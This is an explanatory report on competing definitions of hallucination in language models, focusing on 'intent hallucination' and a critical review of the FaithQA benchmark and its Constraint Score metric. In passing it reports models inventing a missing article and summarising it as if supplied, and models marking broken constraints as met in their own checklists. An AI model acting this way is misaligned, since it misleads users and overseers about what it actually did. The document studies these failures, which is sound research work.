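# Intent hallucination, factual hallucination and unfaithfulness to context in large language models

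## What does "hallucination" mean for a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Their answers are nearly always fluent, which can make mistakes hard to notice. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that doesn't exist, or summarize a document using a figure that isn't in it. Researchers, companies and journalists call such errors hallucinations. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Some computer scientists dislike the term because it suggests that software can perceive.

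In ordinary use, a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, but researchers have never agreed on one definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucinations from answers that openly express uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. The sample is small, and Kim and colleagues are promoting their own definition, but comparing the published definitions shows the same disagreement. They differ partly over confidence, but more over what an answer has to disagree with to count as a hallucination.

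The prompt is everything a model receives before it answers. It normally contains a request, which is what the user wants done, and may also contain supplied context, such as an article to summarise or a contract to explain. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them rather than from what it learned in training. Researchers often grade thousands of answers with an LLM judge, which is another language model whose prompt contains the answer and instructions for marking it. Both human graders and LLM judges need something to compare the answer with.

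### Output checked against a source

In computing, "hallucination" first had a positive sense. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), "hallucinating" in computer vision meant adding plausible detail to an image, for instance to sharpen it. Translation researchers later used the word for a fault. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) describes hallucinations as output that is more or less fluent in the target language but detached from the source sentence. In one example, a model translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and more in that vein. In another, a model turned a sentence about a production volume of 30 million pizzas into a repetitive passage about the United States.

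In one of their tests, which they adapted from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, they took a sentence that the model had translated tolerably well, added a common word to the beginning, and had the model translate it again. They counted a hallucination if the new translation shared almost nothing with the old one. The test didn't require checking any facts, which shows how little their use of the term had to do with truth.

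Summaries are harder to judge, because a summary can depart from its source and still be true. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Any words the article didn't support counted as a hallucination, even if they were true. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added information that wasn't there. In one intrinsic hallucination, a system called Sadiq Khan, then a likely candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor".

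By this standard, 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists' own. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles and included background they knew. One article, for example, never mentioned the year of the election, but the journalist's sentence and one system's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. However, over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. These figures describe small models from 2020 and are no guide to current ones, but it remains true that a statement can lack support in the source without being false.

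Later authors usually repeat Ji and colleagues' definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement that the source can neither support nor contradict. In their intrinsic example, the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 according to the source text, but in 2021 according to the summary. In their extrinsic example, a summary of a text about COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has begun clinical trials, which the text does not mention. Ji and colleagues warn that an extrinsic hallucination is "not always erroneous" and can even be helpful. A later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), gives a simpler example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well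 be accurate, but it is still extrinsic because the reference text does not contain it.

### Chatbots, and the shift to facts about the world

A chatbot often has no source text and answers from what it learned in training. The older definition covers this case only if "source" is defined more broadly. Ji and colleagues had already found this broader use in research on question answering, where the source was "the world knowledge". Under that definition, every false statement counts as a hallucination. News outlets adopted this sense of the word after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

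*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) replaced an older pair of categories with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. A factuality hallucination is an answer that conflicts with verifiable facts about the world or includes inventions that nobody could verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. A faithfulness hallucination is an answer that departs from what the user provided or is inconsistent with itself. In one of the survey's examples, the supplied passage places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in a mountain range.

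The new pair of categories does not correspond exactly to the old one. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) treats intrinsic and faithfulness hallucinations as largely the same, and groups extrinsic and factuality hallucinations together as conflicts with outside knowledge. This grouping fits the Parisian tiger but not the election year in the BBC summary, which came from outside the article and was correct.

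Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to including factuality in the concept of hallucination. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in its input. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false because it is out of date, but they do not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a supplied document puts the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they call this a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a similar distinction and credits it to Augenstein and colleagues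 (2024): judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas hallucination can be defined by whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

This distinction helps developers choose a fix. Newer documents can correct the Tokyo answer, while a model that invents things may need training to decline to answer. People outside the laboratory will find the distinction hard to apply, because training data is rarely open to inspection. Bang and colleagues have to build their own tests from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. The distinction is also of little use to users, because someone who wanted to know where the last Games were held is misinformed either way.

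The dispute has also given "extrinsic" several meanings. Ji and colleagues use it for statements that cannot be verified from the source. Huang and colleagues, restating the older scheme, add that external knowledge bases cannot verify the statement either. Bang and colleagues redefine it as inconsistent with the training data, and Cossio's account includes entities and events that do not exist. Only Ji and colleagues' definition allows for additions that are true and harmless, and this report uses that definition unless otherwise noted.

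### Three things to check an answer against

Researchers in different fields may disagree about whether an answer is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

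Their remedy is to make the choice of yardstick explicit. Every definition of hallucination, they argue, presupposes a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). A grader breaks the answer *y* into its separate claims, the set *C(y)*, and assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown. With *x* for the input, and *T* for the truth function that the reference world *W* and the policy *P* determine, the answer hallucinates if and only if

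∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

One false claim is enough for the formula to count an answer as a hallucination. Changing *W* from a document to the real world can change the verdict on the same answer, as it does for Holmes. The formula does not fully cover the older definitions, though. In one worked example, a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country. Liu and colleagues mark the claim "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination. The annotators of the BBC summaries would have marked it as one, since no document supports it.

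A reader can check a chatbot's answer against three reference points: the world, the supplied material and the request. A statement that is false about the world, or invented and presented as fact, is a factual hallucination. Content that contradicts the supplied material or is not supported by it is a context-grounded hallucination. Hao, Yu and You proposed the term intent hallucination in 2025 for an answer that misses part of the request or responds to something the request did not contain.

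A simple example shows how intent hallucination, factual hallucination and unfaithfulness to context differ. Suppose a user asks a model to "Summarise this article in three sentences". The article, which is invented, is about the first Moon landing. According to the article, the Apollo 11 lander touched down in July 1968 (a mistake for 1969), Neil Armstrong stepped out before Buzz Aldrin, and the two men set up experiments and collected rock samples.

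| Answer | World | Article | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Apollo 11 lander touched down on the Moon in July 1968. Neil Armstrong stepped out first, then Buzz Aldrin. They set up experiments and collected rock samples." | **fails** | passes | passes |
| "The Apollo 11 lander touched down on the Moon, and Neil Armstrong stepped out before Buzz Aldrin. They set up experiments and collected rock samples. Michael Collins stayed in orbit around the Moon." | passes | **fails** | passes |
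| "The Apollo 11 lander touched down on the Moon. Neil Armstrong stepped out first. Buzz Aldrin followed. They set up experiments. They also collected rock samples." | passes | passes | **fails** |

The model faithfully copied the wrong year from the journalist, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, though the reader still gets the wrong date. The sentence about Collins is true and extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues, who favour summaries that draw on accurate background knowledge, might welcome it. In the five-sentence answer, every claim is true and appears in the article. A grader who checks claims one by one, as Liu and colleagues propose, will find no error, because the fault is the number of sentences. To notice it, someone has to reread the request and count them.

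The columns overlap a little more in practice than the table suggests. "Summarise this article" arguably implies an instruction to add nothing, so a strict reader could fail the Collins answer on the request as well. In the table, an answer fails on the request only if it doesn't do what the request states.

### Faithful to what?

Whether the five-sentence answer is "unfaithful" depends on the definition. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent with the provided source, which the answer does. Huang and colleagues also require consistency with the user's instructions, so by their definition it is unfaithful. Alansari and Luqman, who follow Huang and colleagues, give a nearly identical example, in which a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a paragraph and gets a full paragraph back. Cossio's definition also covers both the prompt and the context. The broadest use is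 in machine translation, where *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) classes any failure to follow the translation instruction as a faithfulness hallucination, including output in the wrong language and a refusal to translate. In their discussion of software agents, however, Liu and colleagues list instruction-following errors separately from hallucinations, as cases in which the system has correct beliefs about its surroundings but ignores the goal.

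Some of this disagreement probably comes from a change in what the input is. A dedicated translation system had its task built in and received only the sentence to translate, so "faithful to the input" could only mean faithful to that sentence. A general-purpose model receives the instruction and the material together in one prompt, and its answer can be faithful to one but not the other. When two teams each report a "faithfulness" rate, one may therefore have had graders compare answers with only the documents, and the other with both the documents and the instruction.

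## What is intent hallucination?

Because models often satisfy only some of the conditions in a long request, Hao, Yu and You (2025) developed the concept of intent hallucination in *Beyond Facts*. To catch such failures, they check the answer against each condition in turn.

### A request as a set of constraints

Their basic unit is the intent constraint, a short statement of one requirement that the request places on the answer. "List three European explorers who circumnavigated the globe" contains at least three: the people must be European explorers, they must have sailed round the world, and there must be three of them. Hao and colleagues write *q* for the request and *C(q)* for the set of all its constraints, which joins three smaller sets:

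*C(q)* = *C*<sub>m</sub>(*q*) ∪ *C*<sub>i</sub>(*q*) ∪ *C*<sub>o</sub>(*q*)

The answer must address the mandatory constraints (*C*<sub>m</sub>) first, then the important ones (*C*<sub>i</sub>). The optional ones (*C*<sub>o</sub>) are "desirable but not required". In practice, an LLM extracts the constraints and sorts them by a fixed rule. Places, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else is optional, including exclusions.

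This rule can treat a user's requirement as optional. One request in FaithQA, Hao and colleagues' benchmark, asks for European explorers who "were not born in England or Portugal". The user presumably meant the exclusion to be followed, but the rule makes it mandatory only if the LLM classifies it under places.

The definition of intent hallucination also uses some probability notation. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. *P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*) stands for all those probabilities together, where θ is the model's trained parameters and the dot is a placeholder for any answer. Ideally, the request would affect the answer only through its constraints:

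*P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*) = *P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *C(q)*)

According to Hao and colleagues, the model often answers as if the request had a different set of constraints, *Ĉ(q)*. The hallucinated answer *y*<sub>h</sub> is then a random draw from the wrong probabilities:

*y*<sub>h</sub> ~ *P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *Ĉ(q)*)

They define intent hallucination as the deviation between *y*<sub>h</sub> and the ideal answer *y*, which the model would have drawn from *P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *C(q)*). The model answers a somewhat different request from the one it received, whether or not its statements are true.

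Hao and colleagues don't say how to measure the deviation. Chatbots rarely word an answer the same way twice, so even two good answers to the same request will deviate from each other. The definition also counts the loss of any constraint as intent hallucination, even if the constraint was optional.

### Omission and misinterpretation

Omission means the model ignores a stated requirement. In Hao and colleagues' main example, a user asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to "List three Spain European Explorer who have circumnavigated the globe" (their grammar). They break the request down into listing three European explorers, "particularly from Spain", who circumnavigated the globe. GPT-4o's list includes Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model dropped "particularly from Spain", which is a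 separate issue from whether the answer is also historically false. In their notation, *Ĉ(q)* is *C(q)* with one constraint missing.

Misinterpretation means that the model answers an altered or partly invented request. In the example, the user writes "Provide a summary for the following article" but attaches no article. GPT-4o replies "Here is a summary of your article" and summarises an invented one. Here *Ĉ(q)* includes the content of an article, which *C(q)* lacks. A good answer would point out that the article is missing and either ask for it or decline.

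In these cases the model mostly fills a gap in the request, although "misinterpretation" normally suggests taking a word in the wrong sense. In one FaithQA request, the model must explain how the first of three articles contradicts the second and is supported by the third, but the third article is missing. GPT-4o made up a third article whose arguments supported the first. Sometimes a model states that the missing article is hypothetical before carrying on. Hao and colleagues still count this as a hallucination, although the user is much less likely to be misled.

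The two categories can overlap. Another FaithQA prompt is a request to judge how well a response answers a query, based on an article, but the query is missing. GPT-4o instead assessed how well the response summarised the article, which both omitted the user's task and added a different one. The Magellan answer could also count as a misinterpretation, because leaving out "from Spain" alters the request. The formula does not separate the two categories, since *Ĉ(q)* differs from *C(q)* in both.

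### Why the answer doesn't reveal the cause

Nobody can determine *Ĉ(q)* from an answer alone. Suppose a user asks for a poem with exactly eight words in every line, and one line has nine. The model could have produced the same poem by losing track of the requirement, by treating "exactly eight" as a rough guide, or by trying to meet the requirement and miscounting.

Hao and colleagues found many failures of this sort and suspect that the tokeniser, which splits text into fragments before the model processes it, causes them. Models struggle to count letters or words because the fragments don't match either neatly. If this explanation is right, the model had the correct constraints but couldn't meet them. The nine-word line would then be an ordinary sample from *P*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *C(q)*), the distribution that the definition treats as ideal, so it would not be an intent hallucination. Hao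 and colleagues nevertheless count such failures as hallucinations.

When a version of the request explicitly ruled out anyone born in England or Portugal, GPT-4o still named Magellan and added that he was originally from Portugal. Asked for festivals that people celebrate only in England, it named Midsummer and added that Scandinavia and the Baltic states celebrate it widely. Hao and colleagues conclude that "LLMs know when they are omitting". These comments are hard to explain if the model was answering as though the request didn't include the condition. They are weak evidence either way, though, because a model writes from left to right, and GPT-4o had already named Magellan when it mentioned Portugal. In the original version, the model may also have taken "Spain European Explorer" to mean someone who explored on behalf of Spain, in which case its note about the Spanish flag explains why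 Magellan qualifies.

Intent hallucination is therefore defined by its cause, but the benchmark measures only outcomes. Hao and colleagues write that they detect it by comparing *Ĉ(q)* with *C(q)*, but no step in their method recovers *Ĉ(q)*. Instead, an LLM judge checks whether the answer satisfies each constraint in *C(q)*, and any failure counts, whatever caused it. Their abstract also lists as a finding that the phenomenon "stems from omission or misinterpretation", but they had already defined it that way, so their experiments could not have shown anything else.

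A model can also break a constraint that it can restate correctly. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models write research proposals from briefs with five to eight fixed constraints each, such as resource limits. Over six turns, a scripted user pressed for changes with prompts such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate overall, but the proposals often departed from the constraints. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of these runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

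The rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, and most of the departures that Opus marked were stretches rather than outright violations. Among the runs they read, human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of those in which the user had pressed for changes and 7.7% of single-turn runs. Kruthof acknowledges that the model could have copied the constraints from the brief, which was still in the prompt, so passing the restatement test does not show that the constraints guided the proposal.

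Even so, these failures are hard to describe as a model working from the wrong constraints. When one of the commercial models departed from a constraint, it usually listed that constraint in its closing checklist and nearly always marked it as met. Having the models go back over the brief partway through also had uneven effects. The rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the same visible failure may have different causes in different models. Kruthof's conversations were longer than FaithQA's single requests, so the results may not carry over directly.

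Following instructions doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024), models had to choose one instruction from a list, but often carried one out instead. *The Instruction Gap* (2026), a study of document summaries for businesses, found clear patterns in the instructions that models broke, but could not isolate a single mechanism behind those patterns.

Researchers can learn more by comparing many answers. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) separates how much a model's answers vary when the user's purpose changes from how much they vary when only the wording changes. A researcher could apply the same idea to a single constraint by deleting "from Spain" and checking whether the lists of explorers change. If they don't, the condition probably had no influence. If the condition brings in more Spaniards but Magellan still appears, it must have had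 some influence. This test would show a tendency across many answers, but not why a particular answer failed. The terms "omission" and "misinterpretation" are therefore safer as descriptions of the answer than of what happened inside the model.

### Three senses of "intent"

The name "intent hallucination" is broader than its definition. A user's intent can mean what the request literally requires, what a reasonable reader would infer from it, or a goal that the user never mentions. AI companies want their models to consider more than the literal words. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks them to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly refers to the "letter and spirit" of instructions.

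Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy". The user may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal an answer. Suppose the user is also stuck on a crossword and needs a five-letter word, but hasn't said so.

| Answer | Literal request | Reasonable reading | Unspoken goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheerful." | passes | **fails** | **fails** |
| "Cheerful, glad, merry, content." | **fails** | passes | passes |
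| "Merry." | passes | **fails** | passes |

The table is based on the assumptions that "a word" literally means exactly one, and that a reasonable reader would offer several because "merry" alone would solve the crossword only by luck.

The definition is closest to the literal sense. Hao and colleagues describe intent hallucination as a failure to address "word-level concepts or actions", and they prompt the extracting LLM to look for explicit conditions. But even a literal reading depends on the reader. If the LLM treats "a" as a quantity, *C(q)* includes "exactly one word", and the list of four is an intent hallucination. If it treats "a word" as a loose way of asking for suggestions, *C(q)* doesn't include that constraint, and the list is acceptable. The definition assumes that there is one correct *C(q)* but doesn't specify whose reading determines it. Neither version includes the five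 letters, so the crossword doesn't affect whether the list counts as an intent hallucination.

Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But under Hao and colleagues' scheme, a reply that only asked "One word or several?" would satisfy none of the constraints, although many users would welcome it.

Hao and colleagues treat a clarifying question as a good answer when material is missing, so their definition goes beyond what the request literally says. "Provide a summary for the following article" does not state what to do if there is no article. A reasonable reader infers that the user forgot to attach it and would want to know. The procedure includes this inference by having the LLM check for missing material before it extracts any constraints. If something is missing, the LLM stops and asks for it. The procedure therefore never finishes *C(q)*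 for the request in their main example of misinterpretation, and the formula has nothing to compare *Ĉ(q)* with, so the verdict that the model misinterpreted the request rests on what a reasonable reader would infer.

The definition excludes other unstated requirements, even those that might seem obvious to a person. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models as agents, which take actions to carry out tasks instead of only writing answers. Each of the 205 scenarios began with a simple request, but the right solution depended on things the user had not mentioned, such as someone's privacy or the risk of a catastrophic mistake. The agents could discover these by exploring their simulated surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. An agent could do everything the user explicitly asked and still fail a scenario, and a grader who checked only the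 explicit constraints would find no intent hallucination.

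## How is intent hallucination measured, and how often did models show it?

To measure intent hallucination, Hao and colleagues created FaithQA, a set of 20,068 requests that are hard to follow completely. They also created a metric, Constraint Score, which rates an answer from 0 to 10 by how much of the request it satisfies.

### The requests in FaithQA

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the requests. An LLM judge assessed whether each one was answerable, and human experts then rechecked them. Of these requests, 5,000 test for omission and the other 15,068 test for misinterpretation.

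The omission requests include 3,000 for lists of things that meet several conditions, such as explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and came from neither England nor Portugal. The team took 3,000 concepts from Wikidata, a database that covers the subjects of Wikipedia articles, and had an LLM build a request around each. Well-known concepts got fewer conditions than obscure ones, which complicates the results. The remaining 2,000 requests are for a story or a poem. The team wrote 40 constraints for these by hand, and an LLM worked a random selection of them into each request.

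Some of the writing requests may be impossible. One published example asks for a poem in which every line has exactly seven words, "with each word ending with a different vowel (A, E, I, O, U)". Taken literally, this request is impossible because there are only five vowels for seven words, so any poem will fail however carefully the model reads the request. It is unclear how many other requests have the same problem.

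The test for misinterpretation uses 200 news reports on culture, health, history and technology, and every prompt leaves out something the model needs. In 11,858 cases, the model has to relate three articles to each other, or summarise and compare them, but the prompt contains only two. In the other 3,210, the model has to judge how well a response answers a query based on an article, but the response, the query or the article is missing. The model passes if it asks for the missing item or declines.

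All of these requests are incomplete, so a program that always replied "Something is missing" would get a perfect score. Including some complete requests would have exposed such a program. Without them, a model that passes more often may be more attentive or may just refuse more often.

### From constraints to a score

GPT-4o does the scoring. After extracting and sorting the constraints, it marks each one as satisfied or not. A mandatory constraint has a weight of 3, an important one 2 and an optional one 1. With vertical bars for the number of constraints in a set, the total weight of a request is

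*W*<sub>t</sub> = 3|*C*<sub>m</sub>| + 2|*C*<sub>i</sub>| + |*C*<sub>o</sub>|

The satisfied weight, *W*<sub>s</sub>, is the same sum restricted to the constraints that the answer satisfies. The score is the satisfied share, multiplied by ten:

Constraint Score = 10 × *W*<sub>s</sub> / *W*<sub>t</sub>

An answer scores 10, which Hao and colleagues call "perfect", only if it satisfies every constraint. They interpret 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction, and 7 or less as a sign of major intent hallucinations. These bands overlap at 7 and leave out scores between 8 and 9. In the abstract of the final conference version, Hao and colleagues call the metric "Intent Constraint", which is also their name for each requirement it counts.

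The request for explorers shows how much the sorting of constraints matters. Four of its constraints are mandatory: the answer must be a list, the people on it must be European explorers, they must have circumnavigated the globe, and they must have done so before the 18th century. The number three is a quantity, so it counts as important. The remaining constraint excludes anyone born in England or Portugal. An answer that includes Magellan, who was born in Portugal, could break only this constraint.

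| GPT-4o treats the exclusion as | Total weight | Satisfied weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| optional | 15 | 14 | 9.3 |
| a qualifier (important) | 16 | 14 | 8.8 |
| a location (mandatory) | 17 | 14 | 8.2 |

The sorting rule normally treats the exclusion as optional, so a response that ignores it scores 9.3. Hao and colleagues use this request to illustrate omission, yet the failure they highlight can score in the band for strong adherence. Even under the strictest classification, the score stays well above 7. The same failure lowers the score less in a longer request. With eight mandatory constraints instead of four, a response that ignored the optional exclusion would score 9.6.

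The researchers chose the weights by intuition. Requests typically have two to six mandatory constraints, up to three important ones and up to two optional ones. The researchers argue that the weights counterbalance these frequencies, but the weights amplify the difference, because the most common type of constraint also gets the largest weight. In the first row of the table, the mandatory constraints account for 12 of the 15 points.

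The share of perfect answers is easier to interpret because the weights don't affect it. It is also strict, since an answer that misses one optional constraint fails, and it depends on GPT-4o judging every constraint correctly. Hao and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged constraints with 98.2% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would still misjudge at least one constraint in about one in ten answers to requests with six constraints.

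### How seven models from 2024 did

Hao and colleagues tested seven models, all released in 2024. They left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because few were available at the time and running them was expensive. A short literature search found no rerun of FaithQA on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The table gives the percentage of perfect answers.

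| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lists | 49 | 36 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 44 | 20 |
| Stories | 38 | 31 | 29 | 25 | 34 | 32 | 8 |
| Poems | 40 | 30 | 51 | 27 | 60 | 47 | 7 |
| Judging a response, one input missing | 9 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 29 | 22 | 23 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 22 |
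| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 11 |

GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in about half of the fact lists, and the best model, Llama 3 70B, did so in 57%. Many of the lists that missed a constraint were still factually accurate. When an input was missing, the models gave a perfect answer 4% to 29% of the time. They usually answered as if the input were there, often by inventing it.

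The average scores understate these failures. GPT-4o detected the missing article in only 6% of the summary tasks, yet its average Constraint Score there was 7.6. The imperfect answers still averaged about 7.4, which is above the threshold for major intent hallucinations. It is also unclear how these answers got a score at all, since the procedure is supposed to stop before listing any constraints when content is missing.

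The two measures can also rank models differently. On fact lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more perfect answers than GPT-4o mini or Mistral 7B but had the lowest average score of all seven models, 6.73. Its imperfect answers averaged about 4.8, compared with 7.3 for GPT-4o's. Refusals could explain this, since a refusal names nobody and so satisfies few constraints, but the results don't separate refusals from bad lists.

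On the three tasks with missing content, smaller models tended to give a higher share of perfect answers, although Hao and colleagues write that larger models did slightly better. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o on all three tasks, and Llama 3 8B beat Llama 3 70B on all three, though only by one to four percentage points. Mistral 7B had the highest share on two of the three, despite doing worst on every omission task.

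At least one of Mistral 7B's figures is doubtful, because a breakdown in an appendix conflicts with the main results. It gives the share of perfect answers by topic and by whether the query, the response or the article was missing. The breakdown is labelled "Content Analysis", but only the task of judging a response involves a query and a response, so two labels have probably been swapped. The twelve cells for each model average about 2% for Mistral 7B and 25% for GPT-4o, whereas the main results for judging responses are 23% and 9%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both figures are 29%. The breakdown may come from a different sample of questions, but the low overall pass rates are still more trustworthy than the order of the models.

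The size of the test is also unclear. To save money, the team ran the models on only part of FaithQA, which was 150 questions according to the text but 150 per group, or 1,500 in total, according to a table in the appendix. The larger number fits the results better. If the six groups of fact questions alone had shared 150 questions, each group would have had 25, and no number of perfect answers out of 25 gives the 51% that GPT-4o got on easy culture questions. With 150 questions per group, sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%, and about 5 for a rate near 9%. Most of the gaps between models on the missing-input tasks are therefore too small to mean much.

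### Do more constraints cause more failures?

According to Hao and colleagues, the share of perfect answers "consistently declines" as the number of constraints grows. They split the fact questions into easy ones, with up to four constraints, and hard ones, with more than four. Across seven models and three topics, the share was lower on the hard questions in 16 of 21 comparisons and higher in the other five. Two of those five increases were one percentage point, but Llama 3 70B went from 48% to 66% on culture and from 52% to 63% on history.

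Even the 16 declines are ambiguous. Because the team gave more conditions to less popular concepts, a hard question is usually about something obscure. A model may fail such a question because it loses track of the fifth condition or because it knows too little about the subject, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

The stories and poems give cleaner evidence because their constraints were drawn at random. For stories, the share of perfect answers fell for all seven models, with GPT-4o dropping from 53% to 22%. For poems, it fell for six models and stayed at 51% for Llama 3 70B.

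Some of this decline would occur even if models handled each constraint as well as before. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all four out of four 66% of the time, but all eight out of eight only 43% of the time. The average Constraint Score is more useful here because it measures the share of constraints satisfied. For stories, it fell in every model, so the models got worse at satisfying a given constraint. For poems, it fell in four models and rose slightly in the other three, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 8.88 to 9.16. More constraints probably make some tasks harder, but the effect depends on the task and the model.

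Hao and colleagues also cite the missing-input tasks, where the prompts are longer and the results much worse. These tasks are a poor comparison because a model can fail them by not noticing that input is missing, which is a different problem from losing track of many conditions.

They also report that models failed most often on subjects and actions, and less often on places, times and quantities, measured by the share of answers that broke at least one constraint of each type. This pattern could partly reflect which constraints are common, because a request that names three actions and one date gives a model three chances to get an action wrong and only one to get the date wrong.

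Hao and colleagues compared each pair of models using paired t-tests on the six task averages, one for the share of perfect answers and one for Constraint Score. No pair differed significantly in the share of perfect answers. On Constraint Score, every other model scored significantly higher than Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

The printed p-values are too small, however. They match a normal distribution, which is suitable only for much larger samples, whereas a paired t-test on six tasks should use a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. For GPT-4o against GPT-4o mini, the printed value is 0.0029, while the t-distribution gives about 0.03. All eight differences remain significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after this correction, but about two of the 42 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance if no model differed from any other.

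### Comparison with human scores

To check Constraint Score, Hao and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the omission tasks, half of them fact lists and half creative writing. Five paid students scored the answers, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The team compared the students' scores with those from Constraint Score and from a plain LLM judge, GPT-4o, which rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer addressed the request.

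Constraint Score came much closer than the plain judge to the students' scores. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference from those scores) was 0.50, compared with 4.72 for the plain judge. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points on the scale.

GPT-4o's scores closely matched the students', but the instructions told the students to calculate the Constraint Score themselves. Their annotation form led them through much the same steps as GPT-4o's prompt, from checking for missing material to breaking the request into its elements. The match therefore shows that GPT-4o can carry out the procedure roughly as a person would, but not that the procedure captures what people care about. A student who followed the rules would also have treated "not born in England or Portugal" as optional and given the Magellan answer a 9.3. The plain judge was given a broader question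 than the students, so it was bound to differ from them more. A better test would have asked people how well each answer met the request, without giving them a formula, and then compared both automatic scores with their judgments.

On average, Constraint Score rated responses 0.47 points higher than the students did, while the plain judge rated them 0.73 points lower. A metric that rates responses too highly will miss some omissions. Hao and colleagues also report that 66.3% of Constraint Score's deviations fell within one standard deviation, but this doesn't show that the deviations were small, because about 68% of values in any normal distribution fall within that range.

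None of the 1,000 answers came from the missing-input tasks, which make up three quarters of FaithQA and produced its worst results. For those tasks, the only evidence that GPT-4o's verdicts are right is individual examples.

GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check for this, the team had Claude 3 score 500 examples. Its scores put the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. This is somewhat reassuring, but Mistral 7B did so much worse than the others on the omission tasks that any competent judge would have put it last, which raises the correlation. A correlation also doesn't show whether the two judges would agree on how often models fail.

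FaithQA is good evidence that models from 2024 often missed part of a complicated request and rarely detected missing material. The exact rates and the ranking of the models are much less certain.

### Counting invented and missing requirements directly

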